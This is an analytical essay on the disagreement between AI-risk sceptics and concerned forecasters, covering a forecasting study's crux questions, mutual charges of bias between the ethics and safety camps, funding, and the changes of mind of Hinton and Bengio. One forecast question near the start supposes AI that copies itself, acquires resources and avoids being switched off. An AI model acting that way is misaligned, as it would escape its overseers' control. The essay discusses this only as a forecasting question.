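The researchers used a second measure to find questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. For each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, they calculated how much the two should expect to disagree once they knew the answer.

The best question for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In 49 of the 121 pairs, the answer would do more than the answer to any other question to bring the two participants' views closer. The median concerned participant thought there was a 25% chance of a "yes", and the median sceptic thought there was a 1% chance.

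Rosenberg and colleagues work through the calculation for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of a "yes" | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk after a "yes" | Risk after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The pair now disagree by 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. The researchers combined the pair's estimates into a 22% chance of a "yes", so the expected gap is about 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 points, about one point less than now. The researchers' own logarithmic measure gives a reduction of 5.35%, which they translate into 1.2 points.

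Answering one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks would close about 5% of the gap. Most of that would come from Yael becoming less worried if nothing happened by 2030, since Blake would barely change his mind either way.

Even this 5% depends on combining Yael's and Blake's estimates. By Yael's own numbers, learning the answer would on average leave her estimate of the danger unchanged, because 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%. The gap narrows on average only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than she does. The measure is useful for testing whether belief drives priority because a question scores well only if the two sides predict different answers and their views of the danger depend on the answer.

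The measure can detect a disagreement that rests entirely on one near-term prediction. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who put the risk at 1% and 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove almost all their disagreement, so the question would score 99.3% of the maximum. The real participants' disagreement did not rest on a single prediction in this way.

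The result doesn't rule out that several predictions matter together, because the researchers never asked what people would think if five surprising things all happened by 2030. Such events would probably happen together. Participants may also have imagined different things for the same question. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture an AI that resists a government's attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that technically fits the question.

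### Capability questions that changed little

Many of the questions people argue about in public turned out to be weak cruxes. The table shows some of them and some stronger ones. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't average out as one person's would.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk if "yes" / "no" | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if "yes" / "no" |
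|---|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% / 23.75% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.78% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.39% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
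| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.67% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

The sceptics expected the coding milestone slightly more than the concerned group did, and were twice as likely to expect AI to solve novel maths problems, but they didn't think either would be much evidence about the risk of extinction. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Flint, thought there was a 75% chance that by 2030 a robot could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. He put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1%, and would keep it there whether or not the robot succeeded.

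Some of these sceptics, if asked in 2023, would have predicted that AI would soon do impressive things. They would have changed their minds about the danger if AI had behaved dangerously, for example by seeking power, but not if it had only become better at useful work. So if a sceptic of this kind stays calm when AI beats a benchmark, we shouldn't assume that he is explaining the result away.

The two groups also gave nearly the same chance of "powerful AI" by 2100, which the sceptics put at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

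We can use these forecasts to separate disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. If only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each group's final forecast by its chance of powerful AI gives the risk if such AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 / 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20 / 0.88). This is rough, because it divides one median by another. But convincing the sceptics that powerful AI was certain should raise their forecast only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. They are like the version of Maya who already expected powerful AI but thought people would keep control of it.

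However, the groups disagreed a great deal about how far AI would advance and how soon. The researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said "Never". The concerned group thought there was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the sceptics thought there was a 2% chance. Every sceptic gave this a lower chance than every concerned participant did.

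Some sceptics argued that AI could do 95% of cognitive tasks and still need people for the rest, as had happened with self-driving cars, or that it would lack the robots to act in the physical world. These are beliefs about capabilities, so the groups disagreed about capabilities as well as danger. They mostly agreed about the tasks that people usually test, but not about what would follow when AI could do nearly all of them.

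The 22 participants also disagreed about how a given capability would affect risk. Ten thought economic growth above 15% would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI capable of transforming the economy could also do great harm, while others thought that people must have learned to control an AI if it was doing that much useful work. Each group included people who held each view.

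### Whose change of mind would count

Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become much more worried, and for the concerned group, whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk.

Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would have kept their forecasts exactly as they were, whatever the alignment researchers thought. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. The concerned group would have given the superforecasters' views some weight, but much less than it gave the views of its own experts.

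This fits the explanation that people trust different sources, but they might also want to agree with their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers as a source of information. If careful people whose reasoning you trust have all become worried by 2030, they have probably seen something worrying. The researchers didn't test which explanation was right, and both could apply to the same person.

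The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted that long chains of theoretical reasoning were useful for prediction. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such reasoning, and often started from the observation that many of a continent's large animals died out after humans arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that personality may also play a part. The sceptics tended to spend longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so they may have been more conscientious. That is only an impression from 22 people, but if personality affects which arguments people find convincing, it could influence both their forecasts and which camp they join.

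Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility of motivated reasoning. They ask how much of what people believe about AI risk comes from explicit arguments, how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and how much from factors unrelated to the truth, citing Kunda on the last of these. They can't tell from their results, because a stubborn participant and an honest one could both have ended the eight weeks with the beliefs they started with.

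### The missing question about priorities

The debate measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, not what they thought should get attention and money first. Only some of the sceptics' comments came close to addressing priorities, and these suggest that priorities don't always follow estimates of risk. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

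The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of the population within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave a 32% chance. If other sceptics had the same threshold as the one who made the second comment, the two groups could have agreed about policy despite this gap. Rosenberg and colleagues say that many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, but they quote only a few, and nobody asked the sceptics whether they would fund work to prevent extinction before work to prevent discrimination.

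The choice of participants also limits what we can learn from the debate about the ethics camp. The sceptics were mostly forecasters rather than scholars of AI ethics, and the organizers selected them for their view that extinction was unlikely. Gebru or Mitchell might have rejected the whole exercise, because they think its central question takes attention from present harms. Open Philanthropy also had a stake in the subject, and its staff helped choose who would argue for concern. There is no sign that this influenced anybody's forecasts, but a funder from the ethics camp would probably have chosen a different question.

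*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 272 international experts rank the risks from AI. To connect such rankings with beliefs about capabilities, researchers could apply the method of the 2023 debate to money. They could ask people from both camps to divide a budget between present harms and catastrophic risks, then ask how they would divide it if they knew that AI would be doing its own research by 2030, and again if they knew that it wouldn't. If someone gave the same answer all three times, that would indicate, before any surprise in AI progress, that this belief doesn't drive her priority.

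## The charges of bias that each camp makes against the other

Each camp accuses the other of believing what suits it. People who expect fast progress compare the doubters to climate-change deniers. The doubters reply that talk of superintelligence is advertising, or the creed of a movement with ugly origins. The convenience of a belief is weak evidence of bias, since people can also have good reasons to hold it. To support the charge, a critic has to identify a motive, show that it changed how people weighed the evidence, and rule out honest disagreement.

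The oil company ExxonMobil shows how strong such evidence can be. Its own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. The company stood to lose money from regulation, and honest disagreement can't explain why its public claims contradicted its own research. But this is evidence of deception, and motivated reasoning is harder to prove because someone who has talked herself into a belief says the same thing in private as in public.

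### The "autocomplete" view

In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans accused the American left of refusing to take AI seriously. He quoted four left-wing magazines, The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which had all described language models as machines that predict or rearrange words without understanding them. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traced this view mainly to the linguist Emily Bender, who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major.

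He objects that you can't tell how much a machine can do from a description of how it works. Carbon dioxide warms the planet because it absorbs infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen can't, even though its 0.04% share of the atmosphere sounds far too small to matter. Similarly, a system that "only predicts the next word" may have to learn a great deal about the world to predict words well. This is a good objection to the argument, but it doesn't show why people find the argument convincing.

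Kagan-Kans also finds it odd that critics say both that bosses are replacing workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. These claims can both be true. To save money, companies have often replaced competent telephone staff with recorded menus that callers hate.

Kagan-Kans's best evidence of error is n+1's prediction in autumn 2025 that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology's improvement, "already slowing", would stall. Within weeks, three companies released models that he considers capable of changing daily life. The forecast was wrong about the months that followed, but people make bad forecasts even when they have no motive to.

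He suggests that the motive is hostility, writing that the left has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. Yet most of his explanation doesn't need this motive. He says that left-wing writers took their view from academics, often without knowing that it belonged to an old philosophical dispute about meaning. It is reasonable for a magazine writer to trust a linguistics professor on a question about language. To show that she was biased, we would have to know whether she would have trusted the same professor if the professor had been impressed by AI.

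A reader's comment under the article comes closer to evidence of motivated reasoning. The anonymous commenter, a historian, wrote that humanities scholars worry mainly about what chatbots have done to education and don't much dispute what the machines can do. The historian considers colleagues' claims that ChatGPT gets everything wrong "just cope" in the face of an enormous problem. If this one person's guess about colleagues' motives is right, the priority came first and the belief about capabilities followed.

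Kagan-Kans is accusing magazine writers and people posting on Bluesky, who are mostly not researchers or advocates in AI ethics. He exempts left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders from much of his criticism. Bender and her co-authors connect these commentators to people working in AI ethics, but a careless post by one of their admirers is poor evidence about their own reasoning.

### Replies from the left

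The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026). He pointed out that Americans tell pollsters they are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have often succeeded in opposing data centres, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He wondered whether the accusation of ignorance came from "a desire to change the very terms of the debate", and described Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter. This is also a charge of bias, and it needs the same support as the one he was answering.

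A campaign can win public support and still be wrong about a technology, but these campaigns don't depend on AI being weak. An actor has more reason to strike if a machine can replace her. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Merchant said he wouldn't call AI useless and that hardly anyone disputes that it can write code.

In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy of TechEquity mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups on AI policy in California. Bracy says anyone on the left of AI policy has to admit that many colleagues think chatbots merely trick people into seeing intelligence. But she adds that whether AGI is near doesn't matter politically, because AI is already changing society. TechEquity assumes in its agenda that the effects will be profound.

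If Bracy is right about her colleagues, doubt about AI's power is common among them but has little effect on their priorities. They could give it up and still campaign for the same laws. She also thinks that dismissing AI hurts the left, since people who call a technology fake can't offer much of a plan for living with it. If so, political self-interest would push them towards believing in AI's power, so self-interest doesn't explain their doubt well. They might still enjoy the doubt for other reasons, such as contempt for the people who run AI companies.

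The technology industry has also given people good reason to be suspicious. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told Transformer that the sector had a "credibility problem" because it had spent the decade or so before language models fixated on blockchain and cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. People whom an industry has repeatedly disappointed should doubt its next announcement, at least until they can try the product.

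At least one critic became disappointed with technology before turning to left-wing politics, the reverse of the order that the charge against the left assumes. Replying to that charge, a writer for the website Aftermath said that being "burned by my own techno-optimism" was part of why they turned hard to the left. This is one person's recollection and can't settle the matter.

### Bender's claim about meaning

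Bender herself goes further than complaining about quality. In a passage quoted by Transformer, she wrote that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because it uses only the form of language as training data. Suppose someone locks you in a library of Hungarian books with no pictures and no dictionary. After enough years you might learn which words tend to follow which, and even write passable Hungarian, but you would have no way to connect the word *kutya* with dogs. On Bender's view, a language model is in the same position.

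No test result could overturn this argument, because a higher score would show only that the prisoner had become better at continuing Hungarian sentences. Kagan-Kans observes that Bender has shown little sign of changing her view as the models have improved, but their improvement gave her no reason to change it.

Bender's claim covers only systems that learn from form alone. Developers now also train models on which answers people prefer and on working through problems step by step. If this training gives a model something besides form to learn from, the claim doesn't apply to that model, so the model is not a counterexample.

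A claim about meaning becomes a problem when people use it to forecast what AI will do. A system could lack meaning in Bender's sense and still do most office work. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), make such a forecast when they say that AI won't replace your job but will make it a lot worse. Employment figures could prove that forecast wrong.

The journalist Osita Nwanevu has defended linking the question of whether a model can think to the question of what it can do. In an exchange reproduced by another journalist, Jesse Singal, in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article* (2026), Nwanevu says that asking whether a model can think is also a way of asking whether it can be "a tool for doctors or a doctor". That view is reasonable, but anyone who holds it has to accept evidence from hospitals. If a lack of understanding limits what a model can do, the limits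 should show up in its work. If they don't, either the model does understand or understanding mattered less than Nwanevu thought.

In *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, Singal openly accuses Bender and Hanna of letting their moral outrage about AI colour their assessment of how useful it is. His evidence is that he finds Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a good editor, and that the two struck him as out of touch on an hour-long podcast. Bender had suggested that the podcast's host ask a librarian, instead of an AI system, why Rome fell. Singal admits that he hasn't read their book. He later apologized to librarians for making their job sound like typing words into a catalogue, and said he had made the same mistake he was accusing Bender and Hanna of.

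Singal has identified a plausible motive, but he hasn't shown that it changed Bender and Hanna's judgment. They may mean something different by "useful" than he does. He asks whether users get what they wanted, while Bender and Hanna also count what the industry does to other people and the planet. A better test would be whether they demand less evidence for tools they have no moral objection to. Bender accepts that spell-checkers are useful, but they are also much easier to evaluate than chatbots.

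### Doubt as a political tool

From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking caused cancer, so that governments would have no reason to act. AI companies could promote doubt about superintelligence for the same purpose. It would be easier for them because nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist, and many of the best-qualified experts work for the companies that regulation would restrict.

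University researchers have had their own reason to play down grand predictions. AI pioneers promised too much, and after the highly critical Lighthill report of 1973, Britain's Science Research Council slashed its funding for AI. Researchers who remember such cuts might dismiss superintelligence as a fantasy in order to protect the field's reputation. That motive should be weaker now that AI researchers have little trouble finding funding or jobs.

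Neither motive fits the ethics camp, whose members want the companies regulated and don't want to protect the industry's reputation. Their more likely motive is competition for attention, since a society that fears extinction may care less about biased hiring software. But a safety researcher could equally accuse herself of the opposite bias, and nobody has shown that this competition changed how ethics researchers judged any piece of evidence about AI.

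Either belief can serve the companies' interests. A company that wants to escape regulation can say that superintelligence is science fiction, or that it takes the danger so seriously that no outsider needs to supervise it. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, publicly doubted warnings about superintelligence in the 2010s. By 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, he was defending the climate costs of data centres on the grounds that AGI had the best chance of solving climate change.

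### AGI as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, makes the most developed case against the believers. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that if a machine that can cure cancer and fix the climate is about to arrive, any harm or expense involved in building it looks justified. Governments can put off dealing with today's systems on the grounds that somebody will win the race to AGI whatever they do. Investors keep paying for the chips and data centres that a handful of large companies already control.

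The institute adds that nobody can say clearly what would count as success. Companies point to difficult exams, but these test only the narrow ability to answer questions that have definite answers. In their contract, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. The US government has spent money on vague promises before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly from fear of Japan, and the program failed to meet its own goals.

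To show that most researchers don't share the companies' confidence, AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers that the AAAI published in March 2025. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents weren't giving a date, and someone who thinks current methods are insufficient may still expect better ones within five years. The survey also predates all the models of 2026.

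According to AI Now, warnings about extinction "often have the same effect" as the companies' promises, because they too make AI sound all-powerful. That may be true, but even if the warnings benefit the companies, this doesn't explain why the people who give them fear extinction. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the stronger claim that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and criticizes regulators in several countries for focusing on speculative future systems. Proving intention would require evidence of what the people telling the stories were trying to do.

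In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna are blunter still, calling AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Executives do have an obvious financial motive, which is a good reason not to take their word for how close AGI is. The charge is much weaker against people who want the product withdrawn. Few companies would promote their products by calling for a pause like the one the 2023 open letter requested. Many of its signatories, and many others who have warned of catastrophe before and since, have no stake in an AI company.

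The events of September 2026 make the simplest version of the charge hard to believe. *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said almost everyone there and at OpenAI thought their systems had a decent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Safety researchers still at both companies publicly confirmed that they were worried. Two more AI employees then quit and added their own warnings.

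Merchant doesn't think AI will exterminate anyone, and he has long accused the industry of "doom marketing". But if the fear were only marketing, we would expect employees to dismiss it after leaving, or at least to stay quiet while they had a salary to protect. Public resignations are also hard to explain as advertising for the employer. The employees' statements are good evidence that they are sincere, but not that they are right, and they could still be deceiving themselves.

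Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Transformer how an outsider sees chief executives who say their technology might destroy the world and then build it: "Either they're complete psychopaths or they don't really believe that." But they may think a less careful company would build it if they stopped, a belief that lets a person fear AI and keep working on it. If I were looking for motivated reasoning inside the laboratories, I would start with that belief, because employees have a much clearer interest in believing that a rival would build the technology anyway than in believing that it may kill them.

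Money also can't explain how the fear began. Merchant notes that Elon Musk funded OpenAI's early years ostensibly because he worried about extinction. AI Now says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. If so, belief in powerful AI helped create the companies, whose profits may since have helped sustain that belief.

### The ideologies behind AGI

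Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the motive in ideas instead of profits. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve humans beyond their natural limits, and longtermists give great weight to people in the distant future.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres start with an engineering argument. According to the summary published by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific task, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, many people treat building AGI as an obvious goal because of values rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and other attitudes from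 that tradition remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

The point about testing doesn't depend on any claim about motives, and many safety researchers would agree with it. If AGI can't be tested, that is a reason to worry about people building it.

Gebru and Torres's historical argument explains why some people might want AGI, but not why they expect it soon. Wanting something can make people overestimate its chances, but to show that this happened here, Gebru and Torres would need examples of evidence that people with these values read differently from everyone else. TIME describes them as arguing that the ideologies affect what followers are prepared to tolerate, which is a claim about values, not forecasts. Even if eugenicists had invented the idea of superintelligence, it would be a genetic fallacy to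 infer from its origin that it won't arrive.

The bundle is also too broad to explain the dispute. Torres has written that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". But many effective altruists want to slow AI down. If the two groups share an ideology, that ideology can't explain why only one of them puts catastrophe first.

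*Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the charge and connects it with anti-Black racism. It describes AI safety as an insular community with its own terms, sources and funders. It also objects that companies design their safety frameworks, the rules for handling dangerous models, internally rather than through democratic deliberation. Readers can accept this complaint about who makes the decisions without accepting the claims about eugenics or wishful forecasts.

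### Money and approval

Safety researchers depend on a small number of donors. Leclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, a personal blog post, estimates outside funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110–130 million, and says that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied about 60% of it. But he puts the foundation's spending at only $50–63 million, so the true share may be nearer half. Either share gives a great deal of influence to a foundation whose money comes from one man, Dustin Moskovitz. The second-largest donor Leclerc names is Jaan Tallinn's fund, which has given about $152 million since 2019.

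Ethics researchers have traditionally had smaller grants from more sources. In October 2025, however, ten progressive foundations announced a coalition called Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years on how AI affects democracy, work, education and similar concerns. That averages $100 million a year, while Leclerc expects Open Philanthropy to spend over $130 million on AI safety in 2025. He describes the coalition's budget as about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety, but he is comparing five years with one.

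Leclerc argues that an ethics researcher who calls extinction a distraction is also making a case to progressive foundations for her next grant, whether she means to or not. A safety researcher who calls ethics work technically weak is likewise saying what his funders like to hear. Leclerc doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and writes that the arguments "don't need to be manufactured" but "just need to be selected for."

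Grant committees can link funding to beliefs by choosing applicants who already hold certain views. To find out whether money also changes beliefs, researchers could compare grant recipients' dated forecasts from before and after the award with those of applicants who narrowly missed one.

Leclerc offers an example of the two camps reading the same evidence differently. A 2024 paper found that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety really measure how capable a model is. He says ethics researchers cited it as proof that safety research is for show, while safety researchers cited it as proof that the field needs better benchmarks. He doesn't say how many researchers in each camp cited it this way. Even if he is right, people who start with different opinions of a field will reasonably draw different lessons from its failures.

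People may also want their colleagues' approval. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and Princeton CITP's summary of her talk describes a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that Ahmed and colleagues found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risked all thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that the field's researchers built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

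A young safety researcher who came to expect slow progress might therefore lose friends and career prospects. But the doubters' side punishes dissent too. Ó hÉigeartaigh says people regularly call him a useful idiot for the technology companies. Ethan Mollick, a business professor with measured views on AI, said he would post less on Bluesky because discussing AI there had become fraught. A left-wing journalist replied that perhaps they could "chase him off the goddamn earth too".

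The two groups also have few chances to correct each other. Leclerc, citing *Mind the Gap!*, reports that 83.1% of research collaborations stay within one camp. All of this gives people in both camps a motive to conform, but it doesn't show how much their beliefs would differ without that pressure, because people who already agreed would also choose to work together and trust each other.

### Who left the universities

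Ó hÉigeartaigh offers an explanation in which nobody reasons badly. He told Transformer that the people most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately gone to work in industry, partly because their research needs so much computing power. Those who stayed in universities are therefore more sceptical on average.

The effect could be large. Suppose 100 university researchers split evenly over whether progress will be fast, and 30 of the 50 who expect fast progress leave for companies, along with five of the others. Then 20 of the 65 who stay (31%) expect fast progress, compared with 30 of the 35 who leave (86%). Even if journalists report accurately what they hear, one who trusts only professors will report that most experts are sceptical, and one who trusts only company researchers will report the reverse.

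Colleagues then reinforce the difference. Kagan-Kans thinks the separation has probably made industry too optimistic and academia too sceptical, since people who once had to argue with each other no longer meet. Delays from peer review may widen the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that by the time academics publish, their point is irrelevant. A careful paper about a model two generations old can mislead readers about the current one.

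The evidence for this story is mostly Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience, though he has spent decades in these circles. Field's survey doesn't support it, since the few industry respondents were slightly less confident in existing methods than the academics were. But a typical industry researcher may think differently from someone at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The exodus from universities also wouldn't explain the whole split between the camps. Many safety researchers never worked in a university department, and a professor who is sceptical about AGI won't necessarily work on discrimination. But the exodus could explain why the ethics camp, which is closer to academia, hears so much more doubt about AGI.

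### Why party politics can't explain the split

The safety camp isn't on the right, so the dispute over AI capabilities doesn't fit a simple pattern of left-wing doubt and right-wing belief. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that regularly surveys effective altruists, has found that large majorities of them are on the left or centre-left and very few are on the right. Effective altruists are only part of the safety camp, which also includes the libertarians Aaronson noticed, and the ethics camp doesn't seem to have answered a comparable survey. But if most people in both camps lean left, most of the safety camp expects fast progress despite being on the same side of politics as the ethics camp.

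Donations suggest the same thing, though donors aren't researchers. Leclerc says that Anthropic's backers had given $174 million to Democratic candidates by September 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a group with one fund for Democrats and another for Republicans.

The right is divided as well, so a person's party is a poor guide to whether they fear AI or want more of it. Transformer contrasts the accelerationists in the Trump administration with the anti-technology wing around Steve Bannon, and says that both at least agree AI is real. Bracy attended a Future of Life Institute conference whose participants ranged from supporters of Sanders to supporters of Bannon, and found them "remarkably aligned" on how to govern AI. Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, warned readers of The American Conservative not to let polarization get in the way of careful thought.

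So any political difference between the camps must lie within the left, in how people think about harm and power. Nate Silver, a forecaster and poker player, offers one way to describe it in *It's time to come to grips with AI*. He divides much of American elite life into the "River", whose members like analysis and calculated risks, and the "Village", the progressive class of experts. He places many leading figures of the AI industry in the River. A person from the River naturally asks how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill. Ethics researchers more often ask who has power over whom, and who profits when people believe a prediction.

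These are sketches, and Silver didn't measure anything. But outlooks like these could link beliefs to priorities without either causing the other. Someone who distrusts corporations has a reason to discount a company's claims about its models, and a separate reason to care about workers and surveillance. Someone used to extrapolating trends and multiplying small probabilities by large numbers will more readily accept a forecast of fast progress, and will also give more weight to an unlikely catastrophe. Changing only their forecasts might not change either person's priorities. To test this, researchers could measure people's trust in companies and willingness to act on small probabilities before asking about AI, then check how much of the link between beliefs and priorities remains among people who gave similar answers.

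## People who changed their minds

Critics in both camps argue about motives that nobody can observe directly. A change of mind is easier to check, because we can ask whether the person's belief about capabilities or her priority changed first. Suppose a researcher leaves a project on biased hiring software for one on keeping control of advanced AI. If she had halved her estimate of how long advanced AI would take to arrive a few months before she moved, the new forecast may well have caused the move. But if she revised the estimate only after joining the new project, her new colleagues are more likely to have influenced it.

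Three other details help us judge a conversion:

- The evidence she names. The release of a particular model has a date, so we can check that it came before her change of mind. We can't check "I thought about it some more."
- What the change cost her. People rarely talk themselves into believing that their life's work is harmful. But converts may also gain friends, attention or money.
- When she described it, at the time or only afterwards.

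Even a well-documented change of mind doesn't show how common such changes are. Suppose ten famous researchers say in interviews that a new model shortened their timelines, and that they took up safety work as a result. Those ten could be half of the 20 researchers whose timelines shortened, or 1% of 1,000. The interviews would be the same in either case. Journalists seek out people who resign or renounce their earlier views, and there is no count of the researchers who saw the same models and carried on.

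### Hinton's new forecast

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun for the research on neural networks that made ChatGPT possible. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take "20 years or less" (Fortune, 2023). He also said that AI was advancing faster than our ability to control it. On 1 May, he announced that he had left Google.

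Geoffrey Hinton changed his forecast before he resigned from Google. In Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* (2023), he says he had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and adds, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He based this on the rate of progress, asking people to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier and to project the same difference forward. He gave his new forecast as the reason for his worry, but we can't show that the forecast changed first, because he expressed both in the same interview.

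He gave slightly different versions of his old forecast in the two interviews. He may have been talking about two different things, since an AI could be general-purpose without being smarter than people. But his memory may also have shifted within a few weeks, and a longer forecast makes his change of mind seem more dramatic.

Hinton left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", he wrote in a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023). At 75, he was risking less of his career than a younger researcher would. The change probably hurt his pride more than his career, since he said that part of him regretted his life's work. He could have flattered himself without that regret by predicting that AI would be both powerful and safe, which counts against the cynical explanation that he liked to think his invention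 could end the world.

His politics don't explain the change well either. He calls himself a socialist and thinks that neither the media nor "the means of computation" should be in private hands (The Decoder, 2023), yet he came to expect very powerful AI. Hostility to business doesn't seem to have made him exaggerate the danger, because he said that Google had acted very responsibly and objected when the New York Times implied that he had left in order to criticize it. He also said he had no specific solution in mind, so he had no remedy to promote.

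Some of his first warnings would have suited the ethics camp. He worried that fake photos, videos and text would leave people unable to tell what was true, and he didn't want big for-profit companies to decide that for them.

### Why Bengio changed in 2023 and not in 2019

Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) gives a much fuller account of his own change of mind. For most of his career he had thought of AI as pure science. He started to think about AI's effects on society about ten years earlier, when companies began to use his methods. He did some of the ethics camp's work without belonging to it. He worked on reducing biases that could lead to discrimination, took part in the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, and led an international working group on responsible AI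 from 2020 to 2022.

He had also read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, and understood the argument that a superhuman machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. The argument didn't change his work. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and so saw the danger as distant. In the meantime, he expected AI to do a great deal of good, as long as governments passed laws against discrimination and banned lethal autonomous weapons.

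When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more and more impressed. Then GPT-4 was better at the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call "system 2". He had argued in his papers that AI models lacked ingredients needed for such reasoning, yet OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had also been working for more than two years on a method that might supply what was missing. He now thought, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

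He expected superhuman AI to follow automatically, for a reason he had heard from Hinton. People can convey only about 39 bits a second by speaking. Computers can pass on what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, so many of them can learn in parallel and share the results.

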